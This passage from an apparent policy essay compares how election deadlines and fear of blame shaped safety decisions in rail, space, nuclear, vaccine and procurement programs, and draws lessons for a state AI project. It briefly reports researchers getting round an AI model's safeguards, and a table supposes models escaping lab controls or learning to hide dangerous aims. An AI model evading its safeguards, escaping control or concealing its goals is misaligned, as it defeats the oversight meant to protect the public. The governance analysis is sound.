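The inquiry still found signs of haste. It blamed serious design flaws and sloppy management, and held 54 people responsible, including the former railway minister Liu Zhijun, the Railway Gazette reported. It also found irregular bidding for the signaling contract and lapses by equipment inspectors, according to a New York Times account quoted in Reason Foundation's *China High-Speed Rail Report Cites Flaws in Program Development*. *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012) reports that the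 government admitted expanding the network too quickly. The pressure came from the pace of the whole program over several years, which may be harder to notice than a rush to meet one date.

The Wenzhou train crash slowed the railways for a time. The new railway minister ordered a two-month safety check the next day, and in August the cabinet decided to lower train speeds, according to *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011).

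The full line from Beijing to Guangzhou opened on December 26, 2012, the anniversary of Mao Zedong's birth, as Asia Society's *In 2012 it Was Full Speed Ahead on China's Rails* (2012) noted. One section had opened on the same date in 2009. The timing may be deliberate, but such matches are easy to find. If a country has a dozen notable political dates a year, about 13 percent of openings would by chance fall on one of them or in the three days before.

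### *Challenger*

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan was due to give the State of the Union address that evening. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, many commentators speculated that NASA wanted the shuttle in orbit in time for a live link to the speech.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* concluded that NASA officials had decided to launch without outside intervention. The key participants had denied under oath that anyone outside the agency had pressed them. Witnesses might not have mentioned, or even noticed, an unspoken wish to please the president, but that possibility is not evidence that such a wish influenced the decision.

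The commission did find pressure from NASA's own schedule. The agency had once planned a flight every week, and in 1985 it was still projecting 24 a year by 1990. It had not provided the resources for that rate, and the nine flights in 1985 were already a strain. The schedule had an indirect political origin, because NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising frequent, cheap flights.

NASA held its formal Flight Readiness Review as scheduled on January 15, but this safety gate did not prevent the accident. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. NASA managers challenged the warning, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Thiokol's head of engineering later testified that his staff had been trying to prove the launch would fail, when normally they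 had to prove it was safe. The safety cases that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for AI could weaken in the same way if a project still wrote the document but expected its critics to prove the system was dangerous.

### A Moon landing that missed its date

In March 2019 the White House told NASA to return astronauts to the Moon by 2024, four years earlier than planned. If Trump had won reelection in 2020, a 2024 landing would have come before he left office.

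The new date affected NASA's planning almost at once. In December 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that NASA had not fully compared alternatives to its lunar plans and that the schedule no longer left time to do so. In 2021 GAO warned that NASA might lack suitable ways to track risks across a whole mission.

In November 2021, NASA abandoned its 2024 target for the Artemis landing and blamed a lack of funding (UPI, 2021). It set a new target of 2025, although its inspector general expected delays of several years. In January 2024, it moved the landing to September 2026 to give contractors more time (Cowing, 2024, *Latest GAO Take On NASA's Artemis Problems*).

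The leaders who set the 2024 landing date faced few consequences when it was missed. Trump and Vice President Mike Pence, who had announced the date, had been out of office for almost ten months when NASA gave it up. Trump then won the presidential election in 2024, the year the landing had been due. A leader can take credit for announcing an ambitious target and leave a successor to explain the delay, and so has much more reason to set a date than to make engineers meet it.

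Trump set another date in December 2025, when he ordered a return to the Moon by 2028, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches a New Age of American Space Achievement* (2025). The original target, before 2019, was also 2028, which falls before the end of Trump's second term.

NASA has since added a test to its plan. *Artemis Rewritten* (Chandra, 2026) reports that Artemis III, which was to be the landing mission, will instead practice docking with one or both commercial landers in Earth orbit, and Artemis IV will attempt the landing. NASA also spent two years investigating a problem with the crew capsule's heat shield before Artemis II flew around the Moon in April 2026. It then chose a gentler reentry and left the redesign for later flights, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* reports. NASA accepted some risk to keep the program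 moving, and the crew returned safely.

The 2028 date is still in doubt. *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told employees in September 2026 that Artemis III was about three months behind and that summer 2027 was the "best-case scenario". NASA's inspector general has concluded that the lunar spacesuits may not be ready until 2031. In October NASA said it would wait for test results before choosing between the two landers, according to *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (CBS News, 2026).

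### Reactors for July 4

In May 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to authorize at least three new test reactors, with the goal that they reach criticality by July 4, 2026. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself. Three reactors reached that point in June, and a fourth, built by Aalo Atomics, did so early on July 4. In the announcement by the Department of Energy (2026), Aalo said it had reached criticality only eight months after breaking ground.

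A commercial power reactor normally needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The department instead approved these test reactors under its own legal authority, and said this sped up the work. The safety decision therefore belonged to the same department that had to meet the president's date. Congress had separated nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion in 1974 because it saw a conflict of interest in one agency doing both. A government AI project would recreate that conflict if the department building a model also decided whether it was safe enough to use.

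The goal was also easier to reach than it might sound. The department described Aalo's result as a "zero-power" demonstration, in which the chain reaction produced almost no heat. A reactor run this way is much less dangerous because it needs little cooling and builds up little radioactive waste. The success therefore shows little about how the new process would handle a reactor running at full power. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026), in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, called July 4 a "self-set" goal and noted that the hard part was still to come.

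Choosing a modest milestone can make a political date much safer. The milestone in Trump's order was criticality, which companies could demonstrate without building a plant that generates electricity. The leader of an AI project could similarly ask for a demonstration inside a secure laboratory by a certain day and leave the date of any wider release open. But after a successful demonstration, the project might face pressure to move to the dangerous stage just as quickly.

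### Why accident histories can mislead

Programs that hurried without an accident are less well documented than those that had an accident and an inquiry, so the surviving evidence can make political deadlines seem more dangerous than they are.

Let *q* be the share of accidents in which investigators find schedule pressure, and *p* the share of all programs, safe or not, that worked under it. The accident rate among rushed programs, divided by the rate among unhurried ones, is then

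R = [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Suppose that investigators find schedule pressure in 80 percent of accidents. If half of all programs were under such pressure, R is 4, meaning that rushed programs had accidents four times as often as the others. If 80 percent were under pressure, R is 1 and the two groups had accidents equally often. If 90 percent were, R is about 0.44, and rushed programs had accidents less than half as often. Accident inquiries can help to estimate *q*, the share of accidents that involved schedule pressure, but they cannot supply *p*, the share of all programs that were under it.

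Even *q* may be too high, because investigators who know the outcome tend to notice the warnings that fit it. One of the engineers who opposed the Soyuz 1 flight was worried about the heat shield, which did not cause Komarov's death, yet he looks farsighted today. Other biases hide the dangers of haste. Governments can keep failures secret, and their accounts of successes usually focus on the achievement. In its announcement about Aalo, the Energy Department praised the speed of the new authorization process without explaining which reviews had been shortened.

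Routine audits are less vulnerable to these problems. GAO examined Artemis at a congressional committee's request, not in response to an accident, and found that the comparison of alternatives was missing. Similar audits of many programs, including those with no political deadline, would help researchers estimate *p* and compare accident rates directly.

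## Two election-year vaccine programs compared

In 1976 and 2020, a president campaigning to stay in office backed a federal program to vaccinate the whole country. Both presidents lost. In both years, officials had to decide close to the vote how much evidence of safety was enough. In 1976 they began vaccinating a month before the election and stopped six weeks after the election because of a suspected side effect. In 2020 the drug regulator kept a safety requirement that the White House had resisted, and authorized the first vaccine more than five weeks after the vote.

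### Ford and swine flu

In February 1976, doctors found a new strain of influenza at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey. It was related to the virus blamed for the 1918 pandemic. In March, David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote a memo urging the government to vaccinate everyone.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978), a study commissioned by President Carter's health secretary, criticizes Sencer for treating several decisions as one. Manufacturers needed an answer within about two weeks because they had to secure the eggs in which they grew the virus. Sencer applied that deadline to making the vaccine, planning its distribution, vaccinating 213 million people and monitoring the effects. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to use it.

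At a March 10 meeting, one of CDC's advisers, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already dismissed stockpiling, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travelers could spread the flu faster than that. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised President Ford, later defended immediate vaccination on scientific grounds in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. But even if there was a good case for starting early, it didn't settle what evidence should make a government stop.

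The danger also sounded more certain as the warning moved up through the government. Most of the advisers had privately put the chance of an epidemic between 2 and 20 percent. Sencer called it a "strong possibility". David Mathews, the health secretary, then told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans.

Ford reviewed the plan on March 22 and lost the North Carolina Republican primary to Ronald Reagan on March 23. On March 24 he met a group of scientists and, that afternoon, announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for every American.

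### Did Ford do it for votes?

Sources inside CDC told CBS that the program was unjustified, and the timing made its correspondents suspect a political motive. Neustadt and Fineberg acknowledge that some of Ford's aides may have been pleased to see him look more decisive than Reagan. Ford also made the announcement himself, although Mathews had offered to do it.

The order of events counts against an electoral motive. Ford first heard of the request on March 15 and agreed three days later to a full review. At that review, the day before the primary, he put off his decision until he could hear from the scientists on March 24. His primary defeat therefore didn't start the process, though it may have made a bold announcement more attractive.

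Ford's advisers also warned him that the program would not help him win. If no pandemic came, many people would have sore arms in October for nothing, and if one did come, critics would say he had done too little. An NBC correspondent who questioned Ford's political advisers found none who were enthusiastic about the program. Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that Ford wanted to protect public health and that party politics did not explain the program. Their account relies heavily on participants, who had reason to deny an electoral motive, but Neustadt and Fineberg were working for a Democratic administration and had no obvious reason to protect Ford.

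Fear of blame from voters still led the administration to act fast. Mathews said an official could not face the electorate after a pandemic and explain that the odds had seemed too low to justify the money. Another participant called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head" because it would leak if Ford refused. An adviser who warned in writing that a rival country was close to an AI breakthrough could put similar pressure on a president considering a pause.

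### Continuing and stopping

By late July, no one in the world was known to have caught swine flu in six months. Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper answered that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists sensed that the odds were falling, but officials had never given Ford a number, so they had no lower one to report, and he decided to continue the vaccine program.

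The program was delayed that summer because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers left about 100 million doses unbottled. Congress solved the problem in August by directing all claims to the federal government. It acted after an unexplained outbreak in Pennsylvania, later named Legionnaires' disease, briefly raised fears that swine flu had arrived.

Vaccination began on October 1. On October 11, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their shots, and nine states suspended vaccination. Laboratory tests cleared the vaccine, Ford had his own shot on television, and the program went on. It reached more than 40 million people.

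In the third week of November, a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. More cases followed. Sencer worried that the White House might not agree to stop the vaccinations, but Ford did, and Cooper announced the suspension on December 16. Early estimates suggested that vaccination had raised the risk of the syndrome about elevenfold, to around 1 in 105,000, or roughly 380 cases among 40 million people. Even this small risk was hard to justify when there was no pandemic.

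Ford had already lost the election when the first report came in, so his decision is weak evidence of what he would have done in October. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking at the start what evidence would change the plan, and what the new plan would be. If Ford's officials had answered those questions in March, they could have reconsidered the program in July, when the virus had not spread.

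### Operation Warp Speed and the two-month rule

The Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to produce Covid vaccines in months instead of years. The government paid for factories and ordered doses before the trials had finished so that doses would be ready if a vaccine worked, accepting that it would lose money if one failed. The companies still had to run full trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still had to authorize each vaccine. The program therefore separated making a vaccine from using it, which Sencer had declined to do.

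Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on November 3 and told supporters that one might come "before a special date." According to a 2022 report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, White House chief of staff Mark Meadows asked FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn to shorten the timetable as much as possible.

Over the summer, FDA had told companies that it would want a median of two months' follow-up after the final dose, meaning that at least half the participants had been followed for that long. Krause and Gruber (2020), who worked in FDA's vaccine office, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine usually start within six weeks, and that doctors need some time to notice and assess them. Peter Marks, director of the center that oversaw the office, named Guillain-Barré syndrome as one of the side effects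 he had in mind (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*).

FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) set out the other conditions. A vaccine had to be at least 50 percent effective, and its developer had to follow well over 3,000 recipients for at least a month. FDA also expected to hold an open meeting of outside advisers before authorizing any vaccine.

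FDA sent its draft guidance to the White House in September. Meadows and others objected to the two-month requirement, and on September 23 Trump called the guidance "a political move" that the White House might not approve. On October 6, FDA published the same requirement in briefing papers for its advisers. Hahn told the White House beforehand but did not ask permission. Meadows called later that day to say the formal guidance was approved.

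The subcommittee's Democratic leaders had an interest in blaming a Republican White House, and two unnamed officials said in KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020) that the guidance had simply gone through review. But Hahn's testimony, FDA's internal messages, and Trump's complaint that the rule would make it harder to approve vaccines "before Election Day" all support the subcommittee's account.

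### Results six days after the vote

Pfizer planned to examine its results once 32 trial participants had caught Covid. After discussions with the FDA, it decided to wait for at least 62 cases. Fortune (2020) reported that Pfizer stopped testing participants' samples for the virus during those talks, and that by the time it resumed there were 94 cases. An independent committee examined the data on November 8, and Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced the next day that the vaccine appeared to work.

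A White House official accused Pfizer of delaying the news for political reasons. Press Herald's *Trump rails against medical deep state on timing of Pfizer vaccine news* (2020) found no evidence for this and noted that the company did not know which participants had received the vaccine. *Trump Baselessly Alleges COVID-19 Vaccine Announcement Was Delayed* (2020) reached a similar conclusion. Even so, if Pfizer had kept testing samples, it would have reached 62 cases sooner, perhaps before the election. Trump could then have campaigned on a vaccine that was effective but not yet authorized.

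The two-month rule was only one obstacle to authorization by Election Day. Pfizer applied on November 20, and the FDA took three weeks to decide. At that speed, Pfizer would have had to apply by October 13, almost four weeks before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

### Why the rule held

FDA had told the companies about the two-month rule before anyone knew the results or whether the rule would matter to the election. Because the number was in writing, officials could later defend it and outsiders could check whether it had changed. Hahn told the subcommittee that he opposed changing the guidance partly because the press would report the change and confidence in the vaccine would fall. The guidance was not legally binding, so its strength came largely from the harm that would follow if officials were seen to abandon it.

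The planned public meeting with advisers also gave FDA a reason to publish the requirement without White House approval. Some advisers thought two months was too short, according to FDA slides (2020). The World Health Organization had proposed three months. A president who demanded a shorter period would have had to overrule these experts.

The companies had their own reasons to comply. In September, the heads of nine of them signed Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge*, promising to apply only after a large trial that met the requirements of regulators such as FDA. The pledge set no minimum follow-up, but it made asking for an exception embarrassing. In October, *An Open Letter from Pfizer Chairman and CEO Albert Bourla* said that Pfizer would apply after reaching its safety milestone in the third week of November. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, thought companies would follow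 the guidance because they needed the public to see FDA approve of their vaccines.

Fear of lawsuits was probably less important, because federal law protected Covid vaccine makers from most of them. The pledge mentions public confidence but not liability. In 1976, liability had delayed the vaccine until the government took over the manufacturers' risk.

Career staff helped keep the follow-up rule in place. Marks pressed Hahn for a decision and drafted the papers that made the rule public. Ten days after the FDA published it, Krause and Gruber warned in a medical journal that shortening the follow-up could destroy the scientific credibility of a decision to authorize a vaccine.

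FDA had given way to pressure on a different product that summer. On August 23, the day before the Republican convention, it authorized convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health had doubted the evidence, and Trump had accused FDA of stalling. Hahn overstated the benefits at a White House press conference and then apologized. FDA had the same commissioner and much the same staff in both cases, so good staff alone were not enough to withstand political pressure. The embarrassment over plasma may have made Hahn more determined to protect the vaccine rule.

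The pressure continued after the election. On December 11, Meadows reportedly told Hahn to authorize the vaccine that day or resign. The FDA had decided the previous evening, after its advisers met, to authorize it, so the threat could have saved little time.

### The cost of waiting

Covid killed more than 2,000 Americans a day that December, so critics can reasonably argue that the two-month rule led to more deaths. Pfizer had good evidence by November 8 that its vaccine worked, and it applied for authorization 12 days later. If the rule caused that whole delay, vaccination could have started up to 12 days sooner. The number of lives this would have saved is uncertain, because early doses were scarce and took weeks to give much protection.

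The benefit of waiting is also uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that the delay led to 5,000 deaths and that the vaccines would eventually save 1 million lives. Waiting would be worthwhile if it preserved more than 0.5 percent of that benefit, either by catching a dangerous fault or by persuading more people to get vaccinated. Krause and Gruber thought public confidence was at risk, but this was their judgment rather than a measured effect.

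The trial was also too small to reliably detect a side effect as rare as the one in 1976. About half of its 43,538 participants received the vaccine. At a risk of 1 in 105,000, the chance of even one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome among them would be only about 19 percent. Marks acknowledged that two months was "not perfect" and said that FDA would keep monitoring people after authorization. An AI project could also miss rare failures in testing, so it would need a rule for withdrawing a system as well as one for releasing it.

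### What a state AI project would have

| Support for the safety gate | Swine flu, 1976 | Covid vaccines, 2020 | State AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria written in advance | No rule for stopping | Two months' follow-up and other conditions | Possible, but with less experience to base them on |
| Advisers who meet in public | Advisers did not settle when to stop | Open meeting before authorization | Unlikely if the project is secret |
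| Companies with reputations to protect | Manufacturers mainly wanted protection from lawsuits | Nine companies promised to meet regulators' standards | Absent if the state owns the developer, weaker if it hires contractors |
| Career staff outside the program | CDC proposed, ran and monitored the program | FDA judged vaccines that others had made | Only if a separate body judges safety |

Written criteria would be the easiest of these for an AI project to copy. But the FDA could base its two-month period on long experience of when side effects appear, while an AI project would have little comparable evidence about how long to test a new model.

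Leaders can also remove advisers. Within days of returning to office in January 2025, the Trump administration canceled a meeting of the National Vaccine Advisory Committee and fired every member of two scientific advisory boards at the Environmental Protection Agency, according to *Trump Administration Attacks on Science* (2025), a report by the minority of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

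The biggest loss in a state-run AI program would probably be a developer able to refuse the president's demands. Trump could pressure FDA, but Pfizer decided when to apply and needed the trust of customers around the world. A state laboratory would answer to the president for both the product and the schedule. Secrecy would make resistance even harder, because FDA's staff kept their rule partly by posting it on a public website, and people who posted a classified AI safety requirement could go to prison.

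## Cases in which fear of blame slowed a program

In 1976, Ford's officials hurried the swine flu vaccination program partly because they did not want voters to blame them for a pandemic. Fear of blame can also make leaders hold back. Several have tried to stop or postpone something risky shortly before a vote, though it is often hard to show that the vote was the reason.

### Nixon and the last Apollo flights

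The near loss of the Apollo 13 crew in April 1970 deeply affected Richard Nixon. According to The Planetary Society's *How Richard Nixon Changed NASA* (2014), a summary of a talk by John Logsdon, Nixon then proposed canceling Apollo 16 and 17 before the 1972 election because he feared that an accident on one of them would hurt his chances of winning.

By then the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, so another landing would have won Nixon few votes. In the earlier worked example, an accident took 30 points off a leader's chance of winning. If a fifth or sixth landing added only half a point, the leader would cancel it whenever the risk of an accident was above about 1.7 percent. One of the first seven crewed Apollo flights had nearly killed its crew.

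Both flights went ahead anyway, Apollo 16 in April 1972 and Apollo 17 on December 7, a month after the election. The later date suited Nixon, but that does not prove he arranged it.

Nixon's fear of an accident also does not explain why Apollo ended when it did. Logsdon emphasized that NASA itself gave up the last two planned flights to free money for the space shuttle. NASA attributes those cancellations, made in September 1970, to limited budgets.

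### Coal mines during political meetings

A pattern that repeats every year is more informative than a single president's decision, which could have many causes. In *The impact of political cycle*, Nie, Jiang and Wang (2013) studied coal mine accidents in China using monthly provincial figures from 2000 to 2010. Each province's legislative bodies hold an annual meeting, and officials have a strong incentive to keep the province calm during it and to concentrate on economic growth for the rest of the year. Nie and colleagues found significantly fewer accidents and casualties during the meetings.

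Deaths can fall without mines becoming safer. If a mine produces 20 percent less coal for a month, it should have roughly 20 percent fewer deaths even if the work is just as dangerous. The risk may then return when miners make up the lost output. Local officials also have a reason to hide deaths during a meeting, and official Chinese figures often leave out subcontracted workers.

Research on Chinese companies suggests that officials respond to deaths the public knows about. Fisman and Wang, in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, found that workers at politically connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. The difference was smaller in provinces that promoted safety regulators only if they met safety targets. Connected companies had fewer reported major safety violations than other companies in years without deaths, but just as many in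 years with fatal accidents.

A government AI project would have better political connections than any private company, so inspectors might overlook its faults until an accident made them impossible to ignore. Tying officials' careers to safety could help, as long as they could not meet their targets by hiding failures.

### Germany's oldest reactors

An accident in another country can also make a leader cautious. On March 14, 2011, three days after an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Angela Merkel's government suspended a recent decision to let German reactors run longer. It then ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months while experts reviewed their safety. The state of Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed since 1953, was due to vote on March 27.

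Leaked minutes of a meeting with industry leaders quoted the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, as linking the decision to the coming state elections. Brüderle said the minutes misreported him. Merkel said Fukushima had changed her view of the risk because the accident happened in a technically advanced country. Either motive could explain the timing of the shutdown. Merkel's party lost the state anyway, and that summer the German parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022. A policy meant only to win votes in the state elections would probably not have lasted so long.

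Caution of this kind does not always reduce total harm. Utilities replaced some of the lost nuclear power by burning coal and gas, which also kill people through air pollution. Nobody can trace a particular one of those deaths to Merkel's decision, but everyone would have known whom to blame for a reactor accident.

### HealthCare.gov

Delaying one part of a program can mean rushing another. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, required the federal government to build HealthCare.gov, a website where people in many states could buy insurance. The builders needed to know the rules the site would apply.

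The White House systematically delayed rules on health care, the environment and worker safety before the 2012 election, according to a report carried by The Japan Times (2013). Some agencies were told to wait up to a year before submitting proposals. CBS News' *W.H. delayed Obamacare, EPA rules till after 2012 election* noted that one delayed rule determined who would qualify for subsidies. The administration said the delays were coincidental, but the Cato Institute noted that seven current and former officials had told The Washington Post that many were clearly political.

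*White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (Claims Journal, 2013) reports figures from an independent federal agency that support the officials' account. White House reviews of important rules took an average of 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Senior agency employees said concern about issuing costly or controversial rules before the election had slowed reviews in 2011 and 2012. The average was highest after the vote, perhaps because officials were finishing delayed reviews.

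The website's launch date stayed at October 1, 2013, so a team that received a rule just after the November 2012 election had less than 11 months to build what the rule required. If the rule had come a year earlier, the team would have had almost 23 months.

The federal health department's inspector general (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2017) found that officials had spent too long on policy and left too little time for the website. They resisted bad news and never seriously considered postponing the launch. The site had outages from the first day, and repairs took about two months. The inspector general considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical problem and did not list the election among the key causes. The delayed rules probably made the rush worse, but it is unclear by how much.

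A leader could make the same mistake with AI by postponing a controversial safety standard until after an election while keeping the release date. Testers would then have less time to apply the standard.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government stopped the use of two of Anthropic's advanced AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

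Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on June 11 after its researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable or a second Anthropic model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

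The government's stated reason was national security. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations.

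The withdrawal was close to a pause in the models' use. But the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so at first Anthropic did not know what it had to fix.

Axios, Anthropic and ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) do not link the decision to the November midterm elections. Critics proposed other political motives. Combs (2026) raised the possibility of retaliation in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, and Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* blamed an old grudge.

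The timing also suggests that the election was not the main reason. In May, the White House pulled an order on testing advanced models hours before a planned signing ceremony, as Lawfare reported. Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. By June 12, the election was only a few weeks closer than it had been in May, but officials had a specific warning about a model the public was already using.

That warning may have strengthened fear of blame, because officials could no longer say that nobody had told them. Some already feared a visible disaster. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-enabled cyberattacks could destabilize the banking system. But this shows only that officials feared the harm, and they may have cared more about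 the banks than about who would get the blame.

The government could also act easily because the models belonged to someone else. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". If the government had built the models, withdrawing them would have meant admitting its own mistake. It might not have received the warning either, since an outside company might have been unable to test a secret state model, or might have feared losing government contracts if it reported a fault.

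### When fear of blame protects people

Leaders have the most reason to slow a program when the possible harm would come quickly, the public would notice it, and people could trace it to the leader's decision. The loss of a crew on the way to the Moon would have met all three conditions, but AI risks vary much more in how well they meet them.

| Possible AI harm | When it might appear | Would the public notice? | Could people trace it to the leader? |
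|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a released model to disrupt banks | Within weeks | Yes | Probably, if investigators can identify the model |
| Terrorists use a released model to help make a biological weapon | After months or years | Yes, if they use the weapon | Only if investigators can show that the model helped |
| A model escapes its controls inside a secret laboratory | At any time | Only if someone reveals it | Yes, once the public knows |
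| A model learns during training to hide dangerous aims | Perhaps years later | Not until it acts on them | Possibly, but the leader may have left office |

Fear of blame would do more to delay a model's release than to stop its training. That leaves a serious gap if some of the worst risks arise before release. In a secret laboratory, the same fear could lead officials to conceal an accident.

Even modest doubts that voters would notice an accident and blame the leader can lead a leader to continue a program instead of pausing it. In the earlier example, a leader facing a 15 percent risk paused because the expected loss of 4.5 points exceeded the gain of 4. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that voters learn about the accident in time and, if they do, an 80 percent chance that they blame the leader. The expected loss falls to about 2.9 points, which is less than the gain, so the leader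 continues.

### Blame for falling behind

Losing to a rival can expose a leader to blame, just as an accident can. The rival has good reason to publicize a breakthrough, and critics can easily point to the leader who ordered a pause.

Suppose a pause creates a 10 percent chance that a rival will overtake the project before the vote, and that the leader would lose 20 points if that happened. The expected loss from pausing is then 2 points, the same as if voters had punished the pause as weakness, so the leader in the earlier example would again accept an accident risk of up to 20 percent.

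The withdrawal of Anthropic's models quickly drew criticism. Nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse the withdrawal, warning that it could weaken American cyber defenses, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The Atlantic's headline, *This Is How America Loses the AI Race*, blamed the government's approach for helping rivals. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argued that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere.

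Trump's public position also favored speed. On September 14, seven weeks before the midterms, he dismissed calls for AI guardrails as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said he did not want to give up America's edge over China (WPLG, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026). In polls that month, most Americans said AI was developing too quickly, so he was not simply following public opinion. Raw Story reported that Bessent and other senior officials were privately meeting almost daily about AI's risks and possible safeguards. In Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, Bessent described the aim as balancing innovation and safety while keeping the lead over China.

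Neither Nixon nor Merkel had to weigh fear of blame against the risk of losing a race to a rival country. The United States had already won the race to the Moon, and no rival stood to win a race if Germany closed its reactors, so their cases are weak evidence that fear of blame would slow an AI project competing with China. The government did have a rival in mind in the case of Anthropic's models, and it lifted the controls after 18 days, although by then the company had also fixed the reported weakness.

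## Programs caught by a change of government

A government AI program could easily outlast the leader who started it. Glazer's model of durable projects suggests that a leader who expects to lose an election has a reason to make a favorite program hard to cancel. Officials may rush decisions before they leave, or make lasting commitments that are too expensive for the next government to break. If they fail to protect the program, the next government may cancel it, wasting the money already spent, and sometimes start again later.

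| Program | Haste before the handover | What lasted | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde airliner (1962 treaty) | No clear sign | The whole program | About £880 million of British public money, with little commercial return |
| TSR-2 bomber (canceled 1965) | No clear sign | Its engine, adapted for Concorde | £178 million |
| American chip subsidies (2024–25) | Many awards after the election | Most of the awards | Unclear so far |
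| AI chip export rule (2025) | Issued five days before | Nothing | The work of preparing it |
| AI infrastructure order (2025) | Issued six days before | The plan to put data centers on federal land | Biden's conditions |
| Edinburgh supercomputer (2023) | A promise without secure funding | A building, a power supply and expert staff | At least ten months |

### What makes a program hard to cancel

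A government that cancels a program saves the cost of finishing it but has to pay the cost of leaving, such as compensation to contractors. It gains by canceling if

C − X > V

where C is the remaining cost, X is the cost of leaving and V is the value, including political value, that it places on the finished program.

An outgoing government can change X, C and V. Signed contracts and treaties without an exit clause raise X. Early construction and payments made before the handover reduce C. Spreading jobs over many districts raises V, because some members of the new governing party will then represent voters who depend on the program.

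### Concorde and TSR-2

Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in October 1964 and inherited two expensive aircraft programs from the Conservatives, the British TSR-2 bomber and the Concorde supersonic airliner, which Britain was developing with France. Within days, Labour tried to cancel Concorde but failed. It canceled TSR-2 in April 1965.

The treaty to build Concorde, the UK government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), divided the work, the cost and the proceeds of sales equally between Britain and France. None of its seven short articles provided for either country to withdraw.

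*Concorde* (Owen, 2002) records a seminar of people who had worked on the program. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister in 1964, recalled that government lawyers expected France to win a case at the international court in The Hague if Britain cancelled, with damages of perhaps £200 million. In 1962 the government had estimated that developing Concorde would cost the two countries £150 million to £170 million. Even if that had doubled, Britain's half would have been no more than £170 million. On those figures, it was cheaper for Britain to continue than to cancel, even if the aircraft turned out to be worthless.

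The figures for TSR-2 were very different. According to Hansard (1966), the official record of Parliament, 50 of the bombers would have cost at least £475 million. The government had already spent about £125 million of this, leaving at least £350 million to pay. Ministers expected cancellation to cost about another £70 million, according to Hansard (1968), so canceling would save at least £280 million. They could buy 50 American F-111s instead for about £150 million, including interest.

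| | Concorde | TSR-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate of development cost | £150–170 million, shared with France | £90 million |
| Expected cost of leaving | About £200 million | About £70 million |
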